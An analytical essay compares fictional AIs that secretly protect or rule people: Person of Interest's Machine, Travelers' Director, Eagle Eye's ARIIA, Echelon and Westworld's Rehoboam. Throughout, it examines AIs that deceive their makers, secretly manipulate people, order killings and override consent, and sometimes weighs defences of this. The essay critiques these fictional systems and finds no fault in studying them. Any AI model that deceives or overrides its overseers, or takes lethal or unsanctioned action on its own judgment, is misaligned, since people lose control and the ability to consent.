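Finch tells the others that he never meant anyone to die because of the Machine, and that McCourt is corrupt but not a terrorist. Reese replies that the threat is still real, and that they would be sacrificing one life to save many. TV Tropes' *Death Benefit* picks out his hardest question, which is how many lives must be at stake before the Machine would order a death.

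If the danger from Samaritan is large, doubt about whether killing McCourt would stop it is not enough to defeat the case for killing him. Suppose Samaritan would go on to kill 1,000 people, and killing McCourt had only a 5% chance of preventing that. His death would still save 50 lives on average.

The Person of Interest Wiki compares the dilemma to the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. But the train will certainly kill the five, whereas McCourt's bill harms nobody until Congress, Garrison and Greer have all made further choices. The same reasoning would justify killing Garrison, or the next chairman if he took Decima's money. Samaritan uses similar reasoning when it removes people who might disrupt its plans.

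Shaw says that six months earlier she would already have shot McCourt. She has since got used to saving people, but thinks the team has managed it only by trusting the Machine, so they should trust it now. Her conclusion does not quite follow, because the team had learned to trust that a number meant coming violence, and had always worked out the response themselves. Reese reminds Finch of Simmons, the corrupt policeman who killed Carter after the team had failed to stop him, but Simmons was a violent criminal and McCourt is not.

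Finch says that if the Machine is now asking them to commit murder, "that's a place I can't go." Reese draws his gun and walks into the room where McCourt is sitting. The scene cuts to the police storming the house and finding McCourt motionless on the couch, though viewers later learn that he is alive. According to the wiki, Reese spared him, while in The A.V. Club's reading, the raid interrupted the argument before anyone had settled it. The police shoot Shaw in the leg as the team escapes, and Finch leaves the others after returning to New York.

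### Did the Machine want McCourt dead?

The Machine never confirms Reese's theory in the episode. The A.V. Club wonders whether it had detected that the team was a danger to McCourt, and Mark Watches describes the number as a prediction that the team would probably kill him. This reading is circular, because the team went near McCourt only after getting his number. More simply, the Machine may have considered him a perpetrator and wanted the team to stop him without killing him, as they do with most perpetrators.

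The Machine's choice of recipient for the number also counts against Reese's theory. It was in constant contact with Root, a former contract killer who was crossing the country on its instructions that same week. She was the obvious choice to carry out a murder, but the Machine sent the number to Finch, who was the least likely to agree to one. On the other hand, it did send Shaw in time to help the team escape, which also gave them a second trained assassin. The team could not ask the Machine what it meant, and they do not seem to have considered asking Root.

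If Reese was right, the Machine chose both the aim and the means, and McCourt had no chance to refuse. But Finch, Reese and Shaw could refuse, and the Machine apparently sent no one else to do the job. The killer whom Samaritan used against the pollster Simon Lee could not refuse, because he did not know that anyone was using him.

### Did later events prove Finch wrong?

The refusal had immediate consequences. McCourt telephoned Garrison and promised to get the legislation through, and Garrison gave Decima its 24-hour trial in New York. Greer used it to look for Finch. When Samaritan could not find him, Decima kidnapped Finch's former fiancée, Grace, and he gave himself up in exchange for her.

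Killing McCourt might have delayed Greer, but Greer could have bribed somebody else. The wiki's claim that McCourt's death would have kept Samaritan offline and prevented mass casualties is therefore too strong. Even after the New York trial, Greer did not get the government's feeds until the courthouse bombing. Samaritan also takes power in the simulation in ".exe", but that does not settle the matter, because the Machine never existed in that world and so could not send anyone after McCourt.

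Finch's later conduct makes the refusal look stranger. TVmaze's *return 0 Recap* describes financial markets plunging as his virus spreads around the world. Samaritan asks him on the screens in Times Square whether this is his decision to make, and he replies that it isn't but that he is making it anyway. Finch, who would not kill one corrupt politician, has now harmed millions of strangers without their consent. A critic could fairly say that murdering the politician in 2014 might have prevented that harm.

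Finch's refusal is still defensible, because a team that killed whenever the Machine gave it an unexplained number would let the Machine have anyone killed. Finch could not check its prediction, and if the team had obeyed, nobody would have been left to stop the next mistake. His real failure came afterwards, when he walked away. He had evidence of McCourt's insider trading and had threatened to report him, but the episode does not show him doing so. A scandal might have delayed the bill without anyone being killed.

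### The killings behind the relevant numbers

During the argument, Reese asks Finch what he thinks happened when the Machine gave the government a terrorist's number: "What do you think we used to do for a living?" The second-season episode "Relevance" had already shown Shaw and her partner, Michael Cole, doing this work. According to IMDb, the Machine's display marks them with blue squares because they are government agents acting on relevant targets. The Machine could therefore identify who was acting on its warnings.

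Shaw and Cole could turn down a mission, but they did not know where its information came from, and their targets could not dispute that information. Their employer, an intelligence unit called the ISA, eventually turned on both of them. TV Tropes' *Season 3, Episode 13* describes Shaw later confronting the employee who had assigned the hit teams.

Finch and the government set up this arrangement, and at first the Machine could only supply the names. That excuse became weaker once the Machine escaped government control. It could have stopped sending relevant numbers, but it continued until officials cut the link after the leak. Stopping would have let real terrorists go undetected, but killing was not the only way to deal with them. In "Death Benefit", Root and Shaw take over some of the relevant numbers and leave a bar full of criminals in Miami unconscious. Anyone weighing the 4,000 lives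 that Finch credits to the Machine also has to count the people whom agents like Shaw and Reese killed.

### The flight in "4C"

The ISA could also try to kill someone the Machine wanted to protect, as it does in "4C" (January 2014), when the agency misreads Owen Matthews's number. This time the Machine sends someone of its own to protect Matthews, without first asking the person it sends.

After Carter's death, Reese has left the team, taken his phone apart and set off for Istanbul. The Machine puts him on a different flight. Reese blames Finch, but Finch convinces him that he wasn't involved. US marshals on the plane are escorting Matthews, who worked for an online drug market and whom several groups want dead before he can testify. Reese fights off a series of assassins with the help of Holly, a flight attendant. Finch then discovers that one of the assassins plans to crash the plane.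 When someone raises the question of who is relevant, Reese answers, "The only relevant number on this plane is a hundred and thirty people" (quoted in sunbunny, 2014). He and Finch land the plane safely.

Mark Watches expected to learn that Root had arranged the flight, but found no sign that any person had, and wondered whether the Machine distrusted the ISA. The Machine had good reason to distrust it. If the Machine had simply needed the nearest capable man to save 130 people, few would object to the trick.

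But the Machine seems to have had a second aim. Person of Interest Wiki's *4C* says it was determined to give Reese a reason to go back to Finch. In The A.V. Club's view, the Machine understood that Reese could make peace with Carter's death only by saving strangers whose faces he could see. This may have been true, and Reese does return to the team. But he had decided to quit, and the Machine secretly arranged an experience that would change his mind.

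That is uncomfortably close to the hidden ruler who makes a man miss a job interview. An important difference is that Reese was free to keep travelling after the plane landed. But in the air, he could refuse to help only by letting everyone die, himself included. At the airport, the Machine could at least have told him about the danger and let him choose whether to board.

### Typists, recruits and Fusco

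The typists at Ernest Thornhill's company could quit whenever they liked, and their work was dull rather than cruel. But none of them knew that their employer was a computer trying to keep its memories. Finch had tried to prevent the Machine from keeping them, so it chose the aim as well as the means, and it deceived both its workers and its maker.

It later set up a second company, Thornhill Utilities, whose staff installed and maintained the boxes that let it run in the power grid. The Person of Interest Wiki says that the Machine forbade them to look inside and that one worker who did so disappeared, but it doesn't explain what happened to him. Even if the Machine had no part in his disappearance, its employees were maintaining equipment that Samaritan wanted to destroy, and they could not weigh the danger because they did not know about it. Samaritan's recruit Claire Mahoney was in much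 the same position.

The Machine is more open with its second team. In "Synecdoche", from June 2016, Reese, Shaw and Fusco are trying to prevent the President's assassination when Logan Pierce, Joey Durban and Harper Rose come to their aid. All three are people whose numbers Reese's team once received, and they now knowingly work for the Machine. They have come to save Reese because the Machine gave them the number of his cover identity.

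These three could have refused, though saying no may be hard for people who owe their lives to the team. They also shared the aim Finch had accepted when he began working on irrelevant numbers. But Reese and the others learned only in the middle of an assassination attempt that the Machine had been recruiting without telling them. Because it can recruit its own agents, the Machine depends much less on people who might refuse it.

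Fusco's case is worse, although Finch and Reese are mainly to blame. For almost the whole series, nobody tells him where the team gets its information. In the fifth season he investigates a string of disappearances, and Samaritan labels him a "potential obstructionist". He finds many of the missing people dead in a tunnel just as a demolition crew brings it down on him. While he recovers, Root gives him false papers that the Machine has made for him and his son, but she still doesn't explain. Finch insists that ignorance keeps him safe. Fusco points out that it isn't working, and quits. Finch and Reese tell him the truth in "Sotto Voce", four episodes before the series ends.

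In "The Cold War" the Machine defended risking its friends' lives on the grounds that they shared its belief. Fusco could not have shared it, because he did not know that either AI existed when he walked into the gunfight under the Stock Exchange in the next episode. He could have refused to go, but he was judging the risk without the most important fact. The Machine did not invent the lie, but it kept benefiting from his help.

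### The hired sniper and the wrong roof

In the finale, "return 0", the Machine orders people killed outright, rather than leaving others to infer this from a number. Corrupt police officers take Reese and Fusco to the river, make them kneel and prepare to shoot them. A sniper kills the officers first, and Finch steps out and explains that the Machine hired the sniper. The wiki lists three dead officers among the Machine's victims.

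This killing is much easier to defend than McCourt's would have been, because the officers were seconds away from committing murder. The aim was an ordinary rescue, but Finch had wanted people to decide when to use force, and now the Machine could pay somebody to use it. Its judgement was not always reliable, since it had earlier hired an assassin in "SNAFU" when it wrongly took Reese for a threat.

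Later that night the Machine deceives Finch himself, who expects to die sending its copy to the satellite. Finch locks Reese in the bank vault so that he can go alone, but the Machine frees Reese and guides Finch, who is bleeding from a gunshot wound, to the wrong building. Finch discovers that his case is empty. Reese, standing on the roof across the street with the real case, tells Finch that he and the Machine have a long-standing arrangement.

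Jonathan Nolan says in TV Insider's *The ‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on the Series Finale’s Farewells* that he imagined Reese and the Machine making this deal relatively early on. He traces it to the first episode, when Finch rescued Reese from despair. An unfilmed scene would have shown Reese on the Manhattan Bridge, about to jump. Reese knew what he was agreeing to in the finale, and the Machine did not trick him into dying. But he may have placed little value on his own life when he made the promise that the Machine accepted.

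The Machine chose which of two volunteers would die, and Finch had no chance to refuse. It did not choose the aim, since he and Reese both wanted to destroy Samaritan. An episode earlier, it had left the decision about the virus to Finch. This time it took a decision about his own life away from him, although he had just tried to take the same decision away from Reese.

The choice is also hard to reconcile with what Finch taught the Machine. He had forbidden it to give him special protection, and his last chess lesson was that no person is worth more than another. In Person of Interest Wiki's *Return 0*, Reese says in his farewell that one life can be enough "if it's the right life". Somebody had to die, and the Machine could not honour both men's wishes, so it is reasonable to argue that it was following Reese's wish rather than ranking the two men.

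### Protecting people and then leaving them alone

The series' best defence of the Machine is that it steps in to prevent violence and then lets people get on with their lives. It does not tell Wheeler, the prosecutor Reese saves in the first episode, how to bring up his son or which cases to take. Samaritan, by contrast, keeps interfering in the town of Maple even though nobody there is in danger.

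In the fifth-season episode "QSO", the Machine sends Root to a radio station whose broadcasts Samaritan is using to pass coded messages to its agents. Finch thinks the Machine should have forced the station's host to quit, but Root says it won't interfere with people's free will. The Machine lets the host make a dangerous choice about his own life, though it later allows Finch less freedom.

The defence covers the sniper, the rescue of Matthews's flight and most of the second team's work. It doesn't cover the attempt to bring Reese back to his old job, since nobody was threatening him before he boarded. On the roof there is a real threat of violence, but the Machine overrules a man who has knowingly accepted it. McCourt is a harder case because his bill would probably lead to violence, but only through the decisions of other people. If preventing such distant harm justified killing him, it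 would also justify interfering with almost any vote.

The defence also doesn't cover the people the Machine uses. The typists and the power-grid workers were not in danger until it employed them, and Fusco was in more danger because he helped it. The defence applies even less well to the people who died because of relevant numbers. Some of them were planning massacres, but when an agent like Shaw killed the wrong person, it no longer mattered to that person that the Machine stays out of people's lives.

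## How does the Director in Travelers govern from the future?

In *Travelers*, an AI called the Director makes its own agents by sending minds from a ruined future into the bodies of people about to die. The Machine, by contrast, has to find people willing to act on its warnings. The Director also gives its agents orders, which Finch had tried to stop the Machine from doing.

Brad Wright, a co-creator of the *Stargate* television series, created *Travelers*. It ran for 34 episodes over three seasons, from October 2016 to December 2018. Netflix and the Canadian channel Showcase made the first two seasons together, and Netflix made the third alone.

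The Director operates from the year 2449, according to Metawitches' recap of the finale, *Travelers Season 3 Episode 10* (2019). Humanity is nearly extinct by then, and the survivors live on yeast and recycled water in domes heated by a failing reactor. Grant MacLaren, who leads the show's central team, traces the collapse to our century. Climate change drove people into overcrowded cities, melting ice released ancient diseases, governments fell, and the wars that followed ended in nuclear winter. The Director, a program on a quantum computer, runs the Grand Plan, an attempt to prevent the collapse by changing the past.

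### How a mind gets into the past

To send someone back, the Director needs a record of the exact time, elevation, latitude and longitude of a person's death, which the travellers call a TELL. Smartphones and GPS make such records common in the 21st century. Moments before the recorded death, the Director transfers a traveller's mind into the person's body, "overwriting" the original mind. The traveller then avoids whatever was about to kill the host.

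The Director cannot safely send anyone to a moment earlier than the most recent arrival, so it has few chances to correct a mistake. In "17 Minutes", a second-season episode, attackers ambush and kill MacLaren's whole team in a remote area. To save them, the Director puts a traveller into a skydiver, one of the few possible hosts nearby. She fails, so it puts another traveller into the same woman slightly later, and then several more. Each learns from the previous attempt but has less time, and each arrival erases the previous traveller. The repeated transfers damage the woman's body, so the Director has to switch to a different host, who succeeds.

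The Director is in effect a surveillance AI that watches us from four centuries in the future. It reads the phone data, public records and social media that people leave behind. Brad Wright, the show's creator, got the idea from his daughters' posts. In The TeleVixen's *Travelers Creator and Showrunner Brad Wright Talks Casting and Storytelling*, he calls what we write about ourselves, including the parts that are false, "a permanent record in history going forward for hundreds of years". Our present is already history to the Director, so it can respond to an event within minutes of our time.

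People who understand this can hide. Trevor, the team's engineer, develops a brain disorder and agrees that the Director should replace him with another traveller. His friends want to treat him instead, so they switch off the lights and cameras to stop the Director from finding him. The first traveller, known as 001, fakes his own death. Wright explains in The TeleVixen's *Brad Wright Talks Travelers Season 2 Finale Reveals* that 001 moves his mind into his therapist, then lets his old body appear on camera for the Director to take.

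Most travellers work in teams of five, with a leader, a medic, a tactician, an engineer and a historian who has memorised the local events of the period. MacLaren is an FBI agent. Marcy, the medic, has the body of a woman with an intellectual disability. Carly, the tactician, is a single mother with a violent former partner, Trevor is a high school athlete, and Philip, the historian, is a student addicted to heroin. Between missions they have to pass as these people to everyone who knew them.

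The Director usually gives its orders by taking over a child's body for a few seconds and speaking through it. An adult might die from this, so when it uses adults, it normally chooses ones who are already dying. Metawitches objects that the children walk into traffic or strange neighbourhoods with no control over themselves, and come round confused wherever the Director leaves them. In the third season, the Director uses a program to make a girl named Naomi prevent an accident at a nuclear power plant. TV Tropes says the program fails to shut down afterwards and keeps running in her brain. In the same season, the Director gains a safer way to send messages, through a present-day AI named Ilsa.

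### The protocols

Six numbered rules govern the travellers. Protocol 1, "The mission comes first," forbids them to put a friend or a host's family ahead of an order. When the Director tells Trevor to carry a bomb into a research facility, Philip breaks this rule by disarming the bomb remotely to save Trevor's life.

Protocol 2, "Leave the future in the past," forbids travellers to talk about where they came from, even with one another. Historians also have a secret version, 2H, which forbids them ever to tell anyone that the Director periodically gives them an updated history reflecting the changes so far. Their teammates therefore don't know that the historian is learning things about the Grand Plan and hiding them.

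Doux Reviews (2018) gives Protocol 3 as "Don't take a life, don't save a life, unless otherwise directed." This limits accidental changes to history but leaves every exception to the Director. Protocol 4, "Do not reproduce," presumably keeps travellers from adding people who weren't in the original history. Protocol 5, "In the absence of direction, maintain your host's life," preserves their cover and stops idle travellers from inventing their own tasks. Protocol 6 forbids contact with known travellers outside their team unless the Director approves. A captured team can therefore expose few others, but travellers also have difficulty comparing their orders.

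Three other protocols cover emergencies. Alpha suspends the other rules until a critical mission succeeds. Epsilon applies when somebody threatens the archives where travellers store records for the Director. Omega permanently ends all the rules because the Director has stopped intervening.

Protocol 3 is hardest on Philip, who has memorised the deaths he must not prevent. He writes the victims' names and the time and place of each death on the warehouse wall. In the third episode, he invents a mission so that the team will rescue Aleksander, a boy whom kidnappers are about to murder. The Director exposes the lie by speaking through Aleksander. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 3* (2018) says the Director orders the team to leave the boy to die, but Philip draws his weapon and refuses.

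Two seasons later, Aleksander is a disturbed teenager with a horrific future, and the Director sends MacLaren to kill him. When they meet, MacLaren's kindness does the boy enough good to change the future, and the Director cancels the mission. The killing it ordered was unnecessary, so Aleksander's horrific future doesn't prove that the Director was right the first time. The Director had a record of what he was going to do, which is better evidence than the Machine ever has, but the record described a future in which nobody had helped him.

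### Is anything lost if the host was about to die?

Wright told TV Show Patrol that everyone "who is supposed to die did actually die" and that somebody from the future has taken over the body. On this view, the Director takes almost nothing from the person who dies. If a woman is going to die at 9.15 and a traveller takes over her body one second earlier, she loses one second of life, and the traveller may go on to save thousands of people.

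This reasoning depends on the death being unavoidable, and often it isn't. The original MacLaren was due to die chasing a murderer. By the time he tracks down the other four travellers in the first episode, they have already killed the murderer, but the fifth traveller takes his body anyway. Wright says MacLaren's job made him "perfectly placed to be very, very helpful", which is a good reason to want him but doesn't show that he still had to die.

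The Director could often save even a host who would certainly die without help, because it knows the time and place of the death and has thousands of agents. A traveller who lives on in a dead woman's body for fifty years changes history, just as saving her might change it in unpredictable ways. Eric McCormack, who plays MacLaren, admits in Den of Geek's *Travelers* that "we're already messing with time" by keeping these people alive. The main difference is that a traveller obeys the protocols, while a rescued host would do as she liked. The Director seems to care more about who controls changes to history than about leaving history undisturbed.

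In the third season, a television host has been stirring up hatred of the travellers, and according to the historical record, somebody will murder him. MacLaren and his new FBI partner, Joanne Yates, are protecting him, so he has a fair chance of surviving. The Director overwrites him anyway, and the traveller in his body goes on air and apologises for manipulating his followers. They think he has changed his mind, but he is dead, and the Director has gained a public voice that its critics trust.

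Records can also be wrong. David, Marcy's social worker, had helped her make up an online profile to practise social skills. The programme believed the profile, missed her serious brain injury, and chose her as the host for a medic. The medic has seizures and begins to die. Grace, a programmer from the future who had helped to choose the hosts, saves her by reloading the original copy of her mind, which erases her memories of the present and of falling in love with David. Marcy later learns that 001, the programme's first traveller, had injured her host while testing his own machine for transferring minds.

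Taking over a host can also harm the host's family. MacLaren's wife, Kat, does not know her husband is dead, so she cannot mourn him or decide what to do with her life. She sleeps with a stranger, becomes pregnant by him and suspects him of an affair. Marcy and MacLaren erase her memories when she sees too much, and he later tells her she had asked for the treatment. She eventually throws him out because he is no longer the man she met. Some families benefit. Carly's baby has a mother who loves him, and without her he would have been left with his violent father. But that happened because of who Carly was, and the Director chose hosts for their usefulness to its missions.

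Travellers sometimes take hosts who are not about to die, as 001 does with his therapist. Trevor kidnaps his school counsellor, Grace Day, to keep her away from the accident that should kill her, but the programmer overwrites her anyway. The Director later puts the programmer on trial for taking a host it had not assigned to her, so it officially treats this as an offence. In the finale, MacLaren goes back to 2001, enters his host's younger body and admits that he is ending the man's life 17 years early.

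### The Faction's revolt

The Grand Plan's greatest success also produces the Director's worst enemies, a rebel group called the Faction. In the first season, many teams work together to deflect Helios 685, an asteroid that would have killed millions of people and led to the wars, even though they know this might prevent their own births. The travellers do not disappear, but the future does not recover either. According to But Why Tho? (2018), the Faction forms only after the deflection. Metawitches says that a refuge called Shelter 41 collapsed in an earlier history but survives in later ones, and TV, eh? describes the Faction taking it over.

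The Faction thinks a machine should not tell human beings what to do. According to TV Tropes, the Faction also considers the Grand Plan a failure and expects human solutions to work better. There is evidence that the plan is failing, since a traveller who arrives midway through the first season reports that conditions in the future are getting worse despite everything the teams have done.

The Faction's own solution is to kill two billion people, apparently to prevent overpopulation. It temporarily disables the Director and tampers with the formula for an antiviral drug. Loyal travellers then distribute the drug around the world, spreading a disease deadlier than the one they hoped to stop. The team gets power to the Director in the future, which then overwrites much of the Faction and sends back a cure. The Director had trained its agents to follow instructions without knowing the reasons,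 which helped the Faction use them.

But Why Tho? sympathises with the refusal to follow a computer blindly but sees no point in most of the Faction's killings. Den of Geek's *Travelers Season 3 Ending Explained* finds the Faction's victory ironic because 001, who joins the group in the third season, copies his mind into the internet to take power in the future. The rebels would replace one artificial dictator with another. These are good reasons to oppose the Faction, but they don't show that the Director should rule.

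The loyal travellers rarely argue for that directly. In the finale, when MacLaren proposes carrying on without the Director, Boyd, a traveller in the body of a police officer, objects that inventing their own missions would make them no different from the Faction. The Faction did act without orders, but it was monstrous because it tried to kill two billion people.

A stronger defence of the Director is that it can see how each change turns out, while people in the present can only guess. But this also makes its record very hard to check. Metawitches points out that 001 is the only living person who remembers the original past, because each change to history also changes the memories of everyone who came later. He tells Marcy that nothing the Director has done has made any difference. He is an unreliable witness, since he blames the Director for his wife's death and has tortured and killed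 many travellers, but nobody else can contradict him from memory.

### What happens when the plan fails?

Near the end of the third season, the Faction destroys the travellers' archives in London, Shanghai and Moscow with nuclear bombs. David disarms a fourth bomb in the United States and receives a fatal dose of radiation. The Director sends no doctors and uses his last words to announce Protocol Omega.

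MacLaren tells the FBI this could mean the plan has worked and the future is safe. Yates replies that it could also mean nothing can save the future. Trevor calmly guesses that the Director has already abandoned millions of timelines, with versions of the team in most of them.

In the last episode, 001 kidnaps Marcy to get a code hidden in her brain that would let him disable the Director for good. She shoots herself to keep it from him. He instead spreads his mind across the internet to wait until people build the Director centuries later. Minds from the future then take over the leaders of Russia, China and the United States, and Russia and China launch their missiles.

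Philip can see alternative timelines, a side effect of the historians' updates, and he now sees only one. He realises that somebody has to go back to a time before 001 arrived. Grace explains that the rule against earlier arrivals applies only to journeys of centuries, so a jump of twenty years is safe. The Director had loaded the transfer program into Ilsa during the night. Grace thinks the Director then fell silent because it knew the team would work out the rest.

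The only exact time and place MacLaren can offer is three in the afternoon on August 18, 2001, on the beach where his host met Kat. He arrives there, tells her to give her fiancé another chance, and walks away. He then passes a scientist a warning about Helios. On September 11 he goes to the World Trade Center office where 001 is due to arrive, and emails the Director that the programme will fail and that it should not send 001. The final screen shows that version one of the programme has failed and version two is beginning.

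Before MacLaren leaves, Yates tells him that his people did not stop the collapse of civilisation and may have sped it up. She has a point, because the decline took years in the original history, while the travellers' war has brought a nuclear exchange within days. Their one clear achievement was saving millions of people from Helios, but the missiles will now kill many of them.

The restart's effect on Yates and everyone else left behind is unclear. If abandoned timelines continue, as Trevor believes, the missiles still land and the Director has stopped paying attention. If the restart erases them, it ends billions of lives without warning. Den of Geek reports that fans have discussed a third possibility, that the whole series was a simulation the Director ran before sending anyone back. In that case, the mistakes of version one harmed no one, provided the people in the simulation felt nothing.

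Netflix cancelled the series two months later. In a farewell quoted by GateWorld (2019), McCormack announced that "Travelers Program 1" was complete. In The Companion's *Brad Wright on Amazon's New Stargate* (2022), Wright described how he might have continued the story. MacLaren would have stopped Trevor's host from dying, got Philip's host off heroin and introduced Carly's host to the FBI. The Director had taken these hosts' bodies because the hosts were supposedly beyond saving.

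### Who agreed to any of this?

Many of the travellers volunteered. MacLaren never wanted to do anything else, and saw life in the dome as mere survival. Carly trained as a soldier and gave up the chance of having children. In the finale, she wonders whether an ordinary life like her mother's would have been better. But the Director selected the historians as infants and made every decision for them afterwards.

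Even the volunteers agreed to much that they could not assess. Wright told Den of Geek that travellers "can't know the big picture" in case somebody captures them. That secrecy is sensible for spies, but it means MacLaren cannot judge whether the exchange is worth it when the Director has him save a congressman from a plane crash and let the other passengers die. Finch also left the Machine's users without reasons, but they got a number and had to decide for themselves. Trevor's agreement to be replaced comes closest to informed consent, because he knew exactly what would happen and when. His friends overruled him, and the Director then left him alone.

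Some people of the future seem to have accepted the Director's rule. When 001 complains to Marcy about his wife's death, he admits that "we made the decision to put our fate in the hands of a machine." But that decision can't bind everyone. If Shelter 41 survived only because the Director altered the past, its people owed the Director their lives but had never chosen it as their ruler. Each further change puts more people in that position and may also prevent others from being born.

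The travellers hide the programme from people in the present, who supply the bodies and live with the results. After 001 forces the team to confess on video at the end of the second season, the travellers try to persuade the public that the confessions were untrue. MacKenzie Porter, who plays Marcy, describes them in Comix Asylum's *MacKenzie Porter and Patrick Gilmore Talk Travelers Season 3* as weaving "more lies and more lies" to hide the programme. One could defend the secrecy while the plan depended on an undisturbed record. It is harder to defend once the FBI knows, and by then the travellers are lying mainly to protect themselves.

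The Director makes a bargain with one person in the present, the head of the FBI, who doesn't know whom he is dealing with. According to Mind Matters' *Travelers Portrays AI As A Benevolent God* (2019), he was sitting with his daughter as she was dying of cancer when the Director spoke through her and offered to save her life, warning that a day of reckoning would come. She recovered. Later, when he is preparing to send agents against MacLaren's team, Yates brings him a message that his bargain was never with God, and he calls off the raid. No father could freely refuse such an offer, and the Director made it to a man whose help it would one day need, though it had told its own team to leave Aleksander to die.

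### Is the Director benevolent?

Mind Matters, which objects to the series on religious grounds, says viewers are meant to see the Director as a kindly god who deserves worship. TV Tropes calls the Director "mostly benign". Metawitches is harsher, arguing that the Director's job is to secure the future and that it has no duty to protect the people of the 21st century.

Metawitches' reading fits the plot best. The Director never seeks power for its own sake, and it leaves most people in the present to choose their own jobs, friends and governments. It also shows restraint, since MacLaren insists it cannot simply overwrite healthy world leaders, as the Faction does. But it will sacrifice almost anyone if it calculates that doing so will help the future, and it arranges political deaths as well as preventing disasters. It replaces a congressman with a traveller, then has the traveller assassinated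 in his place to make the congressman a martyr. Someone who benefits from the asteroid's deflection could call the Director a hidden guardian, but to Kat it is much closer to a hidden ruler.

Wright has been more willing to discuss AI in general than to judge the Director. "I'm not as afraid of AI as some people are," he told Yeo, in *‘Travelers’ Wears Its Canadian Heart on Its Sleeve*, shortly before the third season. He added that AI could become dangerous, but could also be very useful if people used it wisely. He told TV Show Patrol that the series is really about how "we have to save ourselves", because nobody from the future is coming to do it. The finale only partly fits that idea. MacLaren's team decides to send him back without an order from the Director, but they can do it only because the Director has already given them the program.

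## How do other films and series treat an AI that protects people in secret?

In film and television, a computer built to protect people usually ends up threatening them, often while still pursuing its original purpose. The table compares the Machine with seven other systems. The sonar in *The Dark Knight* is barely an AI, since it only locates people and a human decides what to do about them.

| Work and system | Is it secret? | Who sets its aims? | Can anyone stop it? | How does it end? |
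|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970): Colossus | No, the US President announces it | The government, then Colossus | No | Colossus rules the world |
| *The Dark Knight* (2008): phone sonar | Yes | Batman | Yes, his colleague Lucius Fox | Fox destroys it after one use |
| *Eagle Eye* (2008): ARIIA | Yes | The Pentagon, then ARIIA | Yes, by wrecking its hardware | Two officers destroy it and its plot fails |
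| *Echelon Conspiracy* (2009): Echelon | Its independent actions are | The NSA, then Echelon | Only by persuading it | It shuts itself down |
| *Person of Interest* (2011–2016): the Machine | Yes | Finch, then increasingly the Machine | Yes, Finch, with a virus | A copy survives and resumes its work |
| *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014): Project Insight | Yes | Conspirators inside a security agency | Yes, by sabotaging its weapons | Its aircraft destroy one another |
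| *Westworld*, season 3 (2020): Rehoboam | Its existence is public, but its control over people is secret | Its co-creator Serac, who comes to obey it | Almost nobody | A man given control tells it to erase itself |
| *Mrs. Davis* (2023): Mrs. Davis | No, people welcome it | Its programmer, partly by accident | Yes, by making a bargain with it | It shuts down as promised |

### ARIIA's duty to the people

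In *Eagle Eye*, a secret supercomputer called ARIIA (Autonomous Reconnaissance Intelligence Integration Analyst) gathers intelligence for the Pentagon. It recommends calling off an operation in Balochistan, but the government goes ahead. The operation goes wrong, and American citizens die as a result. ARIIA concludes that it must remove the executive branch to prevent more bloodshed.

ARIIA claims to act for "We the People", the opening words of the Constitution. It also cites the Declaration of Independence, which says that people may "alter or abolish" a government that destroys their rights. But the Declaration gives that right to the people, whom ARIIA has not consulted, and the Constitution already provides for removing a president through elections and impeachment. ARIIA also tells the civilians it recruits that the Constitution authorises it to call them up for the nation's defence,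 but such powers belong to Congress.

ARIIA plans to explode a bomb at the State of the Union address, killing everyone in line for the presidency except George Callister, the Secretary of Defense, who had agreed with its advice about Balochistan. It is therefore choosing the next president as well as removing the current one. The bomb would also kill members of Congress who had nothing to do with the operation, and the children in a school band.

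Air force officer Ethan Shaw has blocked the plan with a biometric lock. ARIIA kills him in a car crash, then needs his identical twin, Jerry, to open the lock. It has weapons and bomb-making materials put in Jerry's apartment, and phones him in a woman's voice to warn him that the FBI is coming. Jerry could briefly mistake the caller for a hidden guardian, since the danger is real and she knows how to escape it. But ARIIA created the danger, as Greer did with Vigilance in *Person of Interest*.

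ARIIA then guides Jerry through the city by controlling traffic lights, phones and cranes. It threatens Sam, the son of a single mother named Rachel Holloman, to force her to help Jerry. Sam is on a train to Washington with his school band. Jerry and Rachel don't know at first that they are working for a computer. Rachel later wears a necklace to the Capitol without knowing that it is an explosive or that its trigger is inside Sam's trumpet.

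Two officers destroy ARIIA, but only after it has given the order to proceed. Jerry stops the concert by firing a gun into the air, and the Secret Service shoots and wounds him. Callister recommends against building another such system. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve the original problem, because the next president could ignore good advice just as easily.

Steven Spielberg came up with the idea for *Eagle Eye*, inspired by Isaac Asimov's short story "All the Troubles of the World". In the story, a computer that predicts crimes for the whole world secretly manipulates a boy into trying to destroy the computer, because it is tired and wants to die. In the film, the computer manipulates people into acting against the government instead.

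In *Echelon Conspiracy*, a much less successful thriller from the following year, a similar computer reaches the opposite conclusion. Echelon, an NSA surveillance system, sends anonymous text messages to a young engineer named Max. The messages save him from a plane crash and make him rich, but earlier ones led several other Americans to their deaths. Echelon wants Max to help it copy itself onto computers around the world. When he asks its purpose, it says it defends the United States as defined by the Constitution. He then tells it to search for threats to the Constitution. It finds articles warning about its own expansion and shuts itself down.

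Both computers think they are defending the same country and its founding principles, but one tries to kill the government's leaders and the other switches itself off. An instruction to protect the Constitution can evidently be interpreted in very different ways. Echelon's restraint is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on Max asking the right question during a countdown.

### Rehoboam and the people it cannot predict

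Jonathan Nolan created *Westworld* with Lisa Joy. The first two seasons take place mostly in a theme park whose lifelike robots, known as hosts, repeat the same storylines for rich visitors. In the third season, a host named Dolores escapes to Los Angeles in the 2050s and discovers that an AI called Rehoboam has been planning human lives in much the same way.

In an interview before the season began, quoted by Winter Is Coming (2020), Nolan described the idea as "the moment data takes control". He compared it to a steering wheel kicking back in the driver's hands because "the algorithm has started driving", and added, "We're there." In the series, people can see Rehoboam in the lobby of Incite, the company that owns it, but they don't know that it chooses which jobs and relationships will be open to them.

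Rehoboam's co-creator, Engerraund Serac, saw a nuclear explosion destroy Paris when he was a child. He and his brother Jean-Mi wanted to predict human behaviour well enough to prevent another such disaster. Liam Dempsey Sr., the head of Incite, gave them the data they needed but mainly wanted to make money. Serac later murdered Dempsey and disguised the killing as a plane crash. He now uses Rehoboam's forecasts to control governments and threatens the president of Brazil with a coup.

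Rehoboam predicts how each person's life will go and restricts those it classes as risky. Caleb Nichols, a former soldier, can find only construction work and petty crime because the system has predicted that he will kill himself within a decade. Wrong Questions' *Deus Ex* (2020) points out that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. The system pushes people it associates with violence, drug abuse or self-harm into drudgery and prevents them from marrying or having children, which makes them more likely to harm themselves.

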